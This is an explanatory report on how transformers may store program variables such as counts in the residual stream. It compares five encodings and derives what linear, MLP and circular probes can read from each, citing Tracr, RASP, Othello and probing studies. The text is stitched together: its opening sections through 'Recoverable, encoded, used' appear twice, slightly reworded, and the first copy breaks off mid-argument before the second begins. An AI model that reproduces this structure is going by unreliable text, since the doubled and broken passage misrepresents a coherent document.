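# How transformers encode program variables in the residual stream, and how to choose probes for them

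## What it means for a network to store a program variable

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. It splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to produce an output. Researchers sometimes propose a short symbolic program as a description of what a transformer does. The program has variables, such as the number of brackets still open, a token's position in the sequence, or the owner of a square on a game board. If the description is right, the network should hold those quantities somewhere while it runs. A program variable is a name with a value, but a network has only vectors of numbers, which can encode that value in several quite different ways.

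### The residual stream

A transformer keeps one vector at each token position, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as a sum, which after layer ℓ comes to:

```
h(ℓ) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + [Attn(2) + MLP(2)] + … + [Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]
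```

Here h(0) is the embedding, the vector that the network looks up for the token at the start. Attn(k) is the output of the k-th attention layer, which moves information from one token position to another. MLP(k) is the output of the k-th multi-layer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that both groups fold into the neighbouring weights.)

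Each layer reads from the residual stream through a linear map and adds its result back through another. Whatever one layer writes therefore stays in the stream for all later layers, unless one of them cancels it by writing its negative. Layers can also avoid interfering with each other by using different subspaces, that is, different sets of directions in the same vector space.

The residual stream has no privileged basis. If we rotated the whole space and every matrix that touches it to match, the network would behave exactly as before. A single coordinate therefore need not mean anything, so we look for directions and subspaces instead. The stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, but Elhage and colleagues point out that one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model,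 the earlier layers have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions to carry their results. This shortage of dimensions might well favor compact ways of storing variables.

### A three-line program

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond roughly to the parts of a transformer. Its main variables are sequences with one value per token position. For the input "hello", the built-in variable `tokens` is [h, e, l, l, o] and `indices` is [0, 1, 2, 3, 4]. A second type of variable, the selector, is a square table of true and false values, with one entry for each pair of positions.

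RASP has two kinds of operation. An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP layer does. A select-aggregate operation moves information between positions, as attention does. `select` compares positions pair by pair to build a selector, and then, for each position, `aggregate` averages a variable over the positions selected for it.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, present a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Their running example computes the fraction of tokens so far that equal "x":

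```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input "xacx", the first line computes `is_x` elementwise, giving [1, 0, 0, 1]. The second line uses `<=` to build a selector in which each position selects itself and all earlier positions. The third line averages `is_x` over the selected positions, so `frac_prevs` is [1/1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4]. In the compiled network, an MLP layer computes `is_x` and the next attention layer computes `frac_prevs`.

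RASP deliberately lets those three lines leave open how the number 1/3 is represented as a vector. Weiss and colleagues contrast RASP with an earlier hand-built transformer for checking brackets, whose designers had to specify which dimension held which partial result. RASP values also have some underlying numerical form, but the programmer doesn't need to choose it. The compiler does need a specific form, so in Tracr every variable carries a label that sets its form in the residual stream.

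Even when a network follows a program closely, we may not know how it stores the program's variables. Weiss and colleagues wrote a RASP program that counts how often each token occurs and then counts how many distinct tokens share that frequency. They trained a two-layer transformer on the task, penalizing it whenever its attention patterns departed from the program's. It reached 99.9% accuracy, and its attention patterns looked like the program's. These results are good evidence about which positions the network combines, but no evidence about how it encodes the intermediate frequencies.

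A researcher has a program with a named variable and a trained network that may or may not store that variable. If the network does store it, the program doesn't determine its form. Researchers usually look for the variable by training a second, smaller model to find it, and that model has its own built-in assumptions about the form.

### Five ways to store a count

An encoding is a rule that assigns a vector to each value of a variable. If a network uses encoding *e* to store the value *v* at some position, the residual stream there is *e*(*v*) plus everything else the network has written at that position.

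Suppose the variable is the number of x's so far and runs from 0 to 7. For each of five encodings, the table gives invented but representative vectors for the counts 3 and 4.

| Encoding | Count of 3 | Count of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Scalar | (3) | (4) |
| Circular, period 8 | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−1, 0) |
| Curved | (0.61, 1.00, 0.61, 0.14) | (0.32, 0.88, 0.88, 0.32) |
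| Relative-frame, with five y's so far | (−2) | (−1) |

The categorical encoding, also known as one-hot, spends one dimension on each value and switches on exactly one of them. Every value is equally far from every other, so the geometry contains no trace of the fact that 3 is next to 4. The scalar encoding uses a single direction, and the count is how far along it the vector goes. (Lindner and colleagues call this form numerical. Tracr offers it and the categorical form, and no others.)

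A circular encoding stores the count as an angle. With period 8, a count of *v* becomes the point (cos 2π*v*/8, sin 2π*v*/8), so 7 and 0 are neighbours, just as 3 and 4 are. A count of 11 maps to the same point as 3. Adding a second circle with period 5 separates 3 from 11 and gives every count from 0 to 39 its own vector.

In the curved encoding, the count is a position along a line that bends through several dimensions. The example uses four coordinates, which peak at counts of 1, 3, 5 and 7 and fall off smoothly on either side. Nearby counts get similar vectors and distant counts get very different ones. A circle is also a curve, but "curved" here refers to curves that do not have to close up or repeat.

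A relative-frame encoding stores the value by comparison with something else. In the table's example, the network stores the number of x's minus the number of y's. Three x's and five y's give −2, and so do four x's and six y's, so the vector alone does not determine the count of x's. Strictly, *e* therefore depends on the second variable as well as on *v*. The choice of frame also combines with the other four choices. For example, a network could store −2 as a magnitude, a one-hot vector or an angle.

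None of these encodings would look as tidy in a trained network as in the table. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so the eight slots of a categorical encoding can be eight arbitrary directions, each spread over hundreds of coordinates. Scanning the raw numbers for a single 1 therefore won't reveal the variable.

Much interpretability work starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to one direction in activation space and that the projection onto this direction measures how strongly the concept is present. The scalar encoding fits this hypothesis exactly, and so does the categorical encoding if each value counts as its own concept. An angle doesn't fit, because reading it takes two directions together. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that linear directions are the best representation for all concepts,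 from a weak version that covers only some. They find support for the weak version, cite many counterexamples to the strong one, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. Someone looking for a particular variable can therefore start by assuming it is encoded linearly, but needs to check.

### Probes and probe families

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a variable from a network's activations while the network stays frozen. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) formalizes this as a network *f* that produces activations at layer *l* and a classifier *g* that maps those activations to a property *z*. Belinkov stresses that the probe's score depends on the probe, the network, and the data used to train each of them.

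*Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe need not be a classifier, because the property it predicts need not be a category. The paper also predicts the activations from the property, a method it calls an encoding probe. Such a probe estimates *e* directly. Most of the literature instead predicts the variable from the activations, and that is what "probe" means below.

Four probes come up repeatedly. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible value and predicts the value with the highest sum. A linear regression computes a single weighted sum and uses it as the predicted value. A small MLP adds a nonlinear layer between the activations and the output, so it can decode values whose activations form bent or folded arrangements. A circular probe fits two weighted sums, one to cos(2π*v*/*T*) and one to sin(2π*v*/*T*), where *v* is the value and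 *T* is a chosen period, and computes the value from the resulting angle.

The circular probe uses the same functions as linear regression but different targets. A probe family is therefore defined by both the functions the probe can learn and the labels it is trained on. Swapping a linear classifier for an MLP changes the functions, while relabelling the data from "number of x's" to "x's minus y's" changes only the labels. The phrase "we trained a linear probe" specifies the functions but not the labels. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that a probe's architecture determines which representations it can detect, and that the choice of property to probe for is a further assumption.

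There is a decent theoretical reason to start with linear functions. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, observe that a badly chosen restriction on probes can make the same information look accessible in one coordinate system and inaccessible in another. A probe restricted to single coordinates has this defect, since a rotation of the stream could break it. They ask which families of probes have finitely many degrees of freedom and stay intact under every invertible affine change of coordinates (a linear map plus a shift). They prove that for probes with a single numerical output, the only such families are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the degree 1 case. The result has no bearing on the labels, and Lee and Kondor deliberately leave the target property abstract.

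### Recoverable, encoded, used

"The network represents the count" can mean at least three things: the count is recoverable from the activations, the network stores it in one particular encoding, or the network uses it to produce its output. Papers easily conflate these meanings, but evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Recoverability, the weakest of them, requires only that some function of the activations returns the variable. In the compiled "xacx" network, a linear probe for `is_x` would succeed on the embeddings, before the layer that computes `is_x` has run, because the embedding already has a dimension for the token "x". But no probe for `frac_prevs` could do better than guess from the statistics of the data until the attention layer brings in information from other positions, because before then the vector at each position holds only that position's own token and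 index.

A probe can also score highly by learning the task itself. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who trained probes on randomised labels that a probe could get right only by memorising. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity and nonlinear ones low. Belinkov also discusses Pimentel and colleagues, who argued instead for using the most complex probe available to estimate how much information the activations contain.

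I think much of this quarrel goes away once recoverability and encoding are apart.

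## What it means for a network to store a program variable

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to produce an output. Researchers sometimes propose a short symbolic program as a description of what a transformer does. The program has variables, such as the number of brackets still open, a token's position in the sequence, or which player owns a square on a game board. If the description is right, the network should hold those quantities somewhere while it runs. A program variable is a name with a value, and the network's vectors of numbers can represent that value in several quite different ways.

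### The residual stream

A transformer keeps one vector at each token position, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as a sum, which after layer ℓ comes to:

```
h(ℓ) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + [Attn(2) + MLP(2)] + … + [Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]
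```

Here h(0) is the embedding, the vector that the network looks up for the token at the start. Attn(k) is the output of the k-th attention layer, which moves information from one token position to another. MLP(k) is the output of the k-th multi-layer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that both groups largely fold into the neighbouring weights.)

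Each layer reads from the residual stream through one linear map and adds its result back through another. What a layer writes stays in the stream for all later layers, unless one of them erases it by writing its negative. Layers can also avoid interfering with each other by using different subspaces (sets of directions) of the stream.

The residual stream has no privileged basis. Rotating the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. A single coordinate therefore need not mean anything, so it makes sense to look for variables in directions and subspaces. The stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, but Elhage and colleagues point out that one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below have 100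 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions to carry their results. Because dimensions are so scarce, training might well favour ways of storing a variable that use fewer of them.

### A three-line program

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposed a small programming language, RASP, whose operations correspond roughly to the parts of a transformer. Its main variables are sequences with one value per token position. For the input "hello", the built-in variable `tokens` is [h, e, l, l, o] and `indices` is [0, 1, 2, 3, 4]. RASP also has selectors, which are square tables with a true or false entry for each pair of positions.

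Operations are either elementwise or select-aggregate. An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP layer does. A select-aggregate operation moves information between positions, as attention does. `select` compares positions pair by pair to build a selector, and `aggregate` then averages a variable over the positions marked true in each row of the selector.

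Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, present a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Their running example computes the fraction of tokens so far that equal "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Take the input "xacx". The first line computes `is_x` elementwise, giving [1, 0, 0, 1]. The second line uses `<=` to build a selector in which each position selects itself and all earlier positions. The third line averages `is_x` over those positions, so `frac_prevs` is [1/1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4]. In the compiled network, an MLP layer computes `is_x` and the attention layer after it computes `frac_prevs`.

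Those three lines don't specify which vector represents the number 1/3, because RASP is designed to hide such details. Weiss and colleagues contrast it with an earlier hand-built transformer for checking brackets, whose designers had to specify which dimension held which partial result. RASP values have some underlying numerical form, but the programmer doesn't need to know it. A compiler has to specify that form, so Tracr gives every variable a label that determines how it is represented in the residual stream.

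Knowing that a network follows a program closely is not enough to tell how it stores the program's variables. Weiss and colleagues wrote a RASP program that counts how often each token occurs and then counts how many distinct tokens share that frequency. They trained a two-layer transformer on the task, with an extra penalty whenever its attention patterns departed from the program's. It reached 99.9% accuracy, and its attention patterns looked like the program's. These results are good evidence about which positions the network combines, but no evidence about how it encodes the frequency it computes as an intermediate step.

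A trained network may or may not store a given variable from a program, and the program does not determine what form the stored variable would take. Researchers usually look for the variable by training a second, smaller model to find it, and that model has built-in assumptions about the form.

### Five ways to store a count

An encoding is a rule that assigns a vector to each value of a variable. If the network stores the value *v* at a position using the encoding *e*, the residual stream at that position is *e*(*v*) plus everything else the network has written there.

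Suppose the variable is the number of x's so far, which runs from 0 to 7. The table gives an invented vector for each of the counts 3 and 4 under five encodings.

| Encoding | Count of 3 | Count of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Scalar | (3) | (4) |
| Circular, period 8 | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−1, 0) |
| Curved | (0.61, 1.00, 0.61, 0.14) | (0.32, 0.88, 0.88, 0.32) |
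| Relative-frame, with five y's so far | (−2) | (−1) |

The categorical or one-hot encoding spends one dimension on each value and switches on exactly one of them. Every value is equally far from every other, so the geometry contains no trace of the fact that 3 is next to 4. The scalar encoding uses a single direction, and the count is how far along it the vector goes. (Lindner and colleagues call this form numerical. Tracr offers it and the categorical form, and no others.)

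A circular encoding stores the count as an angle. With period 8, a count of *v* becomes the point (cos 2π*v*/8, sin 2π*v*/8), so 7 and 0 are neighbours, just as 3 and 4 are. A count of 11 maps to the same point as 3. A second circle with period 5 separates them, and the two circles together give every count from 0 to 39 its own vector.

In the curved encoding, the count is a position along a line that bends through several dimensions. The example uses four coordinates, which peak at counts of 1, 3, 5 and 7 and fall off smoothly on either side. The vectors are similar for nearby counts and very different for distant ones. A circle is also a curve, but "curved" here refers to curves that need not close up or repeat.

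A relative-frame encoding stores a value relative to something else. In the table's example, the network stores the number of x's minus the number of y's. Three x's and five y's give −2, and so do four x's and six y's, so the vector alone doesn't determine the count of x's. This means *e* depends on the second variable as well as on *v*. A relative frame can be combined with the other encodings, since a network could store that −2 as a magnitude, a one-hot vector or an angle.

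All of these encodings would look less tidy in a trained network than they do in the table. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so the eight slots of a categorical encoding can be eight arbitrary directions, each spread over hundreds of coordinates. Scanning the raw numbers for a single 1 therefore won't reveal the variable.

Much interpretability work starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to one direction in activation space and that the projection onto this direction measures how strongly the concept is present. The scalar encoding fits this hypothesis exactly, and so does the categorical encoding if each value counts as its own concept. An angle doesn't fit, because it has to be read from two directions together. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which linear features are the best representation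 for all concepts, from a weak version that covers only some. They find support for the weak version, cite many counterexamples to the strong one, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. Whether a particular variable is encoded linearly therefore still has to be tested.

### Probes and probe families

A probe is a small model trained to predict a variable from a frozen network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) formalizes this. The network *f* produces activations at layer *l*, and the probe is a classifier *g* that maps them to a property *z*. Belinkov notes that the probe's score depends on both the network and the probe, and on the data each was trained on.

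*Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that the property need not be a category, so the probe need not be a classifier. It also predicts the activations from the property, a method it calls an encoding probe. In this report's notation, an encoding probe estimates *e* directly. Most of the literature instead predicts the variable from the activations, and "probe" has that meaning below.

Four probes come up repeatedly. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible value and predicts the value with the highest sum. A linear regression computes one weighted sum and uses it as the predicted value. A small MLP adds a nonlinear layer between the activations and the output, so it can decode values whose activations form bent or folded arrangements. A circular probe fits one weighted sum to cos(2π*v*/*T*) and another to sin(2π*v*/*T*), where *v* is the value and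 *T* is a chosen period, then calculates the value from the resulting angle.

The circular probe learns the same type of function as linear regression but is trained on different targets. A probe family is therefore defined by both the functions that the probe may learn and the labels that the researcher trains it on. Replacing a linear classifier with an MLP changes the functions, while relabelling the data from "number of x's" to "x's minus y's" changes only the labels. A description such as "we trained a linear probe" leaves out the labels. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) treats both the probe's architecture, which determines the representations it can detect, and the choice of property to probe for as assumptions.

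There is a decent theoretical reason to start with linear functions. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, show that a badly chosen restriction on probes can make a property look accessible in one coordinate system and inaccessible in another, even though the information is the same. A probe restricted to single coordinates has this defect, because rotating the stream could break it. They ask which families of probes stay the same under every invertible affine change of coordinates (a linear map plus a shift) and have only finitely many degrees of freedom. They prove that for probes with a single numerical output, the only such families are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the degree 1 case. The result has no bearing on the labels, and Lee and Kondor deliberately leave the target property abstract.

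### Recoverable, encoded, used

"The network represents the count" can mean at least three things: that the count is recoverable from the activations, that the network stores it in one particular encoding, or that the network uses it to produce its output. These meanings are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Recoverability is the weakest condition, requiring only that some function of the activations returns the variable. In the compiled "xacx" network, a linear probe for `is_x` would succeed on the embeddings, before the layer that computes `is_x` has run, because the embedding already has a dimension for the token "x". For `frac_prevs`, the probe needs information from earlier positions, but until the attention layer has run, each vector holds only its own position's token and index. Beyond the first position, even a very powerful probe could do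 no better than a guess based on the statistics of the data.

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. Belinkov describes how Hewitt and Liang checked for this by training probes on randomised labels, which a probe could get right only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity, while nonlinear probes tended to have low selectivity. Belinkov also discusses Pimentel and colleagues, who argued instead for using the most complex probe to estimate how much information the activations contain.

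Distinguishing recoverability from encoding resolves part of this disagreement. Any encoding that gives different values different vectors contains the same information about the variable, so a sufficiently strong probe will succeed whether the values are encoded as one-hot vectors, points on a circle or points on a bent curve. Such a probe is good for testing recoverability but nearly useless for telling the encodings apart. Supporting a claim about the encoding requires comparing which restricted families of probes succeed. Even this may not reveal every encoding the network uses. Barez and colleagues warn that a structure a researcher has identified and can manipulate may be only one of several that the network has for the same concept.

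A network can store a variable without using it. The compiled network keeps a dimension for the token "a" through its last layer, so a probe for "is this token an a?" would score perfectly, though the task only requires knowing whether the token is an x. When Lindner and colleagues trained a projection to compress this network's 14 dimensions into 8, the projection discarded the "a" dimension and the network still solved the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which trained models also encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not need. To show that a network uses a variable, a researcher has to intervene on the activations and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Hu and colleagues add that even a clear effect does not establish what a component does, partly because later components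 can compensate for the damage.

Negative results also need careful interpretation. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), the failure of all attempted probes is strong but defeasible evidence that the information is absent. This seems right, but the strength of the evidence depends on how much the probes differ. Ten linear classifiers trained on the same labels amount to roughly one attempt. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a network trained on the board game Othello, for which "mine versus theirs" is often a more natural way to represent a square than "black versus white". A researcher who tried only black-and-white labels would be testing for a different encoding from the one in the network.

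## What a linear probe can and cannot read from each encoding

We can work out by hand how a mismatch between probe and encoding affects the probe's performance. Suppose a variable *v* takes each value from 0 to 9 equally often, and the residual stream contains only its encoding *e*(*v*), without noise. If a probe fails under these conditions, it fails because of the encoding, and more training data won't help.

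As a function of the digit, the output of a linear regression is

```
g(v) = w₁·e₁(v) + w₂·e₂(v) + … + w_d·e_d(v) + b
```

The functions of *v* that the probe can read exactly are therefore the linear combinations of the coordinates of *e* and a constant. A function on ten digits is a list of ten numbers, so all such functions form a ten-dimensional space. If the encoding has *d* dimensions, the functions the probe can read form a subspace of at most *d* + 1 dimensions. The probe's weights can rotate along with the stream, so we can choose convenient coordinates without changing what the probe can read.

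### Derivation: the categorical encoding

Digit *k* switches on only slot *k*, so a linear probe can read any function *g* of the digit by giving each slot *k* the weight *g*(*k*). The weights 0, 1, 2, …, 9 return the digit, the weights 0, 1, 0, 1, … return its parity (whether it is odd), and a weight of 1 on each prime slot and 0 on the rest returns whether it is prime.

A linear probe can memorise labels if the encoding gives every value its own dimension, although the debate over probe capacity is mostly about nonlinear probes. A successful parity probe on such an encoding is rather uninformative. Its weights are just a lookup table learned from the researcher's labels, so the network may never have computed parity.

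The lookup table fails on values missing from the training data. Suppose the researcher leaves out every 7 and fits a regression with a tiny penalty on the weights. Slot 7 never switches on during training, so its weight stays at zero, and the probe returns its constant for every 7 in the test data. That constant is the mean of the other nine digits, about 4.2. Under a scalar encoding, the same procedure would return 7. Testing on a held-out digit therefore distinguishes the encodings, even though both give a perfect score on digits in the training data.

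### Derivation: the scalar encoding

If the stored number is *x* = *v*, linear regression recovers *v* exactly with a weight of 1. If the network uses a different scale or offset, the regression's weight and constant compensate for it.

A ten-way linear classifier is exact too, which is less obvious, since 3 sits between 2 and 4 on a line and no single cut can isolate it. But the classifier only has to give the right digit the highest of its ten scores. Give digit *k* the score

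```
s_k(x) = kx − k²/2 = x²/2 − (x − k)²/2
```

The term *x*²/2 is the same for every *k*, so the digit nearest to *x* gets the highest score. When *x* is 3, the digits 2, 3 and 4 get scores of 4, 4.5 and 4.

The same trick works for any encoding. The scores *e*(*k*)·*x* − |*e*(*k*)|²/2 are linear in *x*, and the highest score belongs to the vector *e*(*k*) nearest to *x*. Without noise, a ten-way linear classifier is therefore exact whenever the ten digits have different vectors, even if those vectors were chosen at random. So even this linear probe tests only whether the digit is recoverable. The 150-way linear classifier in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), for instance, reads character counts from a rippled curve in a few dimensions.

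A linear probe reads parity poorly from the scalar encoding. It can only split the digits into a low group and a high group at a threshold, and no threshold classifies more than six of the ten digits correctly. With the cut between 0 and 1, calling the low group even and the high group odd is right for 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Moving the cut up by two gains one correct even digit and loses one correct odd digit, so the total stays at six. A cut just above an odd digit gets five right. A least-squares fit to parity has an R² (the share of the target's variance that the probe explains) of only 0.03.

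The encoding does contain the parity information. A ten-way classifier followed by a lookup table would get parity right every time, because picking the highest score is a nonlinear step.

### Derivation: the circular encoding

If the digits lie on one circle of period 10, then *e*(*v*) = (cos 2π*v*/10, sin 2π*v*/10). A ten-way classifier can score each digit *k* by the dot product of *e*(*v*) and *e*(*k*), which equals cos(2π(*v* − *k*)/10). The score is 1 for the right digit, about 0.81 for its two neighbours and less for the rest, so the classifier is exact again.

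Regression does much worse. The readable functions are now a constant plus one wave of period 10, while the target climbs steadily from 0 to 9 and then drops back to 0. To find the best fit for a general period *T*, let *A* be the average of *v* cos(2π*v*/*T*) and *B* the average of *v* sin(2π*v*/*T*). Over a full cycle the two waves have mean zero and variance 1/2, and they are uncorrelated with each other, so together they explain a variance of 2(*A*² + *B*²). Writing ω for the complex number e^(2πi/*T*), the sum of *v*ω^*v* over one cycle is *T*/(ω − 1), which gives *A* + i*B* = 1/(ω − 1). Since |ω − 1| = 2 sin(π/*T*),

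```
explained variance = 1 / (2 sin²(π/T))   = 5.24 when T = 10
total variance     = (T² − 1) / 12       = 8.25 when T = 10
R²                 = 5.24 / 8.25         ≈ 0.63
```

As the period grows, R² approaches 6/π², or about 0.61. An R² of 0.63 is hard to interpret because a noisy scalar could produce the same value. The individual predictions are more informative, since the fitted probe outputs 3.5 for both 0 and 4, and 5.5 for both 5 and 9.

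Adding a second circle, of period 5, raises the R² to 0.81, and adding circles of periods 10/3, 5/2 and 2 in turn raises it to 0.90, 0.97 and 1. The full encoding has nine dimensions, because the circle of period 2 collapses to a line. The constant term makes ten, so a linear probe can read any function of the digit. A one-hot vector is a point on all five of these circles at once, apart from a constant and a rotation. In a stream without a privileged basis, circular and categorical encodings of ten digits therefore differ only in which periods carry the variance.

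Parity is a wave of period 2, so over a full cycle of ten digits it is uncorrelated with any wave of period 10, and a least-squares fit from the single circle has an R² of exactly zero. A threshold cuts the circle into two arcs, and because odd and even digits alternate around it, the best cut classifies only six of the ten digits correctly. If the network adds a coordinate of period 2, a linear probe can easily read parity from it.

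Conversely, a circular probe cannot accurately decode a scalar encoding. Its two weighted sums, fitted to the cosine and the sine, are both linear functions of *v* that equal zero at *v* = 4.5. The decoded point therefore always lies on the same line through the origin, and its angle takes only two values. The probe returns 2 for every digit from 0 to 4 and 7 for every digit from 5 to 9.

Linear probes had this kind of trouble with hue, a circular variable, in a real network. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, 2026) generated pictures of simple faces from known settings and trained linear probes to predict those settings from the features of DINOv3, a pretrained vision model. For positions and sizes, the correlation between predicted and true values was at least 0.98. For skin hue it was 0.93, and the predictions bent away at both ends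 of the range, because a linear probe can't represent the wrap from 1 back to 0. A correlation of 0.93 corresponds to an R² of about 0.86. If the hues were evenly spread, that is well above what a linear probe could get from one circle, so DINOv3 probably doesn't store hue as one plain circle.

### Derivation: the relative-frame encoding

As an example of a relative frame, consider one occupied square on a board. Let *c* be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white, and let *t* be +1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. Suppose the network stores *t* and the product *r* = *c*·*t*, which is +1 if the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 otherwise. Because *t*² = 1, the colour is *c* = *r*·*t*.

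| *r* (mine or theirs) | *t* (player to move) | *c* (colour) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

The colour is +1 when *r* and *t* agree and −1 when they differ, so it is the exclusive-or of the stored values, up to a sign. A linear probe cannot compute it from those two values alone. According to *The XOR Problem*, a university course chapter, a linear threshold can compute all 16 yes-or-no functions of two yes-or-no inputs except exclusive-or and its negation.

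If the four rows are equally common, *c* is uncorrelated with *r* and with *t*, so least squares gives both a weight of zero. (*Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks*, a programming exercise, solves this case with inputs of 0 and 1 and gets zero weights and an output of 0.5 everywhere.) Logistic regression also gives zero weights, because its loss is convex and the gradient there is zero. That gradient is minus one half of the average of *c* times each input, and each average is zero. The trained probe therefore gives every disc a 50% chance of being black. A threshold chosen by hand could get three of the four rows right, but neither training method finds it.

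The probe fails because the right weight on *r* depends on whose turn it is. The weight should be +1 when black is to move, since *c* = *r*, and −1 when white is to move, since *c* = −*r*. A probe trained on all positions together averages the two and gets a weight of zero.

Training a separate probe for each value of *t* therefore fixes the problem, as does giving the probe the product *r*·*t* as an extra input. An MLP probe with only two hidden units also works, since *c* = ReLU(*r* + *t*) + ReLU(−*r* − *t*) − 1, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The simplest fix is to keep the linear probe and train it on *r* instead of *c*. In the Othello research, *Emergent World Representations* (2022) used black, white and empty as labels and concluded that the board state had no simple linear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023)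 found one by relabelling the squares as mine and yours.

Real data are rarely balanced, which makes the failure harder to spot. If 70% of the discs belong to the player to move, a linear probe for colour can use *t* alone to guess that player's colour for every disc, and it will be right 70% of the time. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score a probe can reach from simple inputs a "floor" and proposes comparing every probe score with it. Here the floor is 70%, so a score of 70% would not be evidence that the network stores anything about the individual discs.

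Relative frames don't always cause this problem. If a network stores the number of x's minus the number of y's, and also the number of y's, both as scalars, their sum is the number of x's, which a linear probe can read exactly. If it stores them as angles α and β instead, the probe has to compute cos(α + β), which equals cos α cos β − sin α sin β. A linear probe can't compute these products, and when the angles are independent and evenly spread, it recovers nothing about the sum. The problem in the board example also comes from a product.

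### A bent line that passes for a straight one

A linear probe can also succeed while giving the researcher the wrong idea of the encoding. If the scalar encoding is bent so that the ten digits sit at 20° steps along a half circle, linear regression of the digit still has an R² of 0.98. Along a quarter circle, the R² is 0.999. With any noise in the activations, few people would notice the gap between these values and 1.

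Because the curve bends, pushing the activations from 0 towards 9 along the probe's direction would move them off it. The midpoint between the vectors for 0 and 9 is the centre of the circle, a full radius away from the vectors for 4 and 5.

A linear probe can also read more functions from the bent encoding. On a circle, a straight cut can separate any single point from the rest, so a threshold can detect whether the value is exactly 5. On a straight line, a threshold can isolate only 0 or 9, and for 5 it does no better than always predicting "no". Training a linear probe for one middle value is therefore a better test of whether the encoding is straight than checking for a very high R² in a regression. However, if the activations are noisy, a failed probe is only weak evidence of a straight line, because the neighbours of 5 lie only 6% of a radius lower along the direction that singles it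 out.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) gives a real example from the language model Llama 2-7b. Earlier work had shown that a linear regression could predict the release year of a song, film or book from the model's residual stream. Modell fitted the target function along with the weights, to find the functions of the year that the activations best predict linearly. The best one was very close to the year itself, consistent with the earlier work. But several others were also readable, and after a rotation they roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. A scalar encoding could not have produced these, because only linear functions of the year can be read from it. Modell also proves a continuous version of the rule at the start of this section's algebra, showing that the shape of the curve and the set of linearly readable functions determine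 each other.

Bracket depth seems to be similar. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes for it have high accuracy in all three language models studied. But in the Gemma models, depths 2 to 10 have nearly the same direction and depth 0 has a different one, so with depth 0 included, the depths do not look like evenly spaced points on a line through the origin.

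Kutluozen and colleagues go further and argue that, with enough features, linear decodability does not require training. They prove that if a target is reasonably smooth, a linear probe on a wide enough set of random features can, with high probability, predict it as accurately as desired. They tested this in a simulation where the variables were the two coordinates of a point in a square. A fixed set of 256 random waves scrambled the coordinates, and a small network processed the result. With about 100 hidden units, a probe on the untrained network's random features reached an R² close to 1, matching a probe on a trained network.

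To tell the two apart, they reversed the regression, predicting the features from the variables. This reverse R² is the share of the features' total variance that a linear function of the variables explains. With 1,024 hidden units, it was 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights, 0.78 for one trained without the penalty, and about 0.2 for the random network. All three had a forward R² of 1. The square of points stayed flat in the first network but bent into a saddle in the random one.

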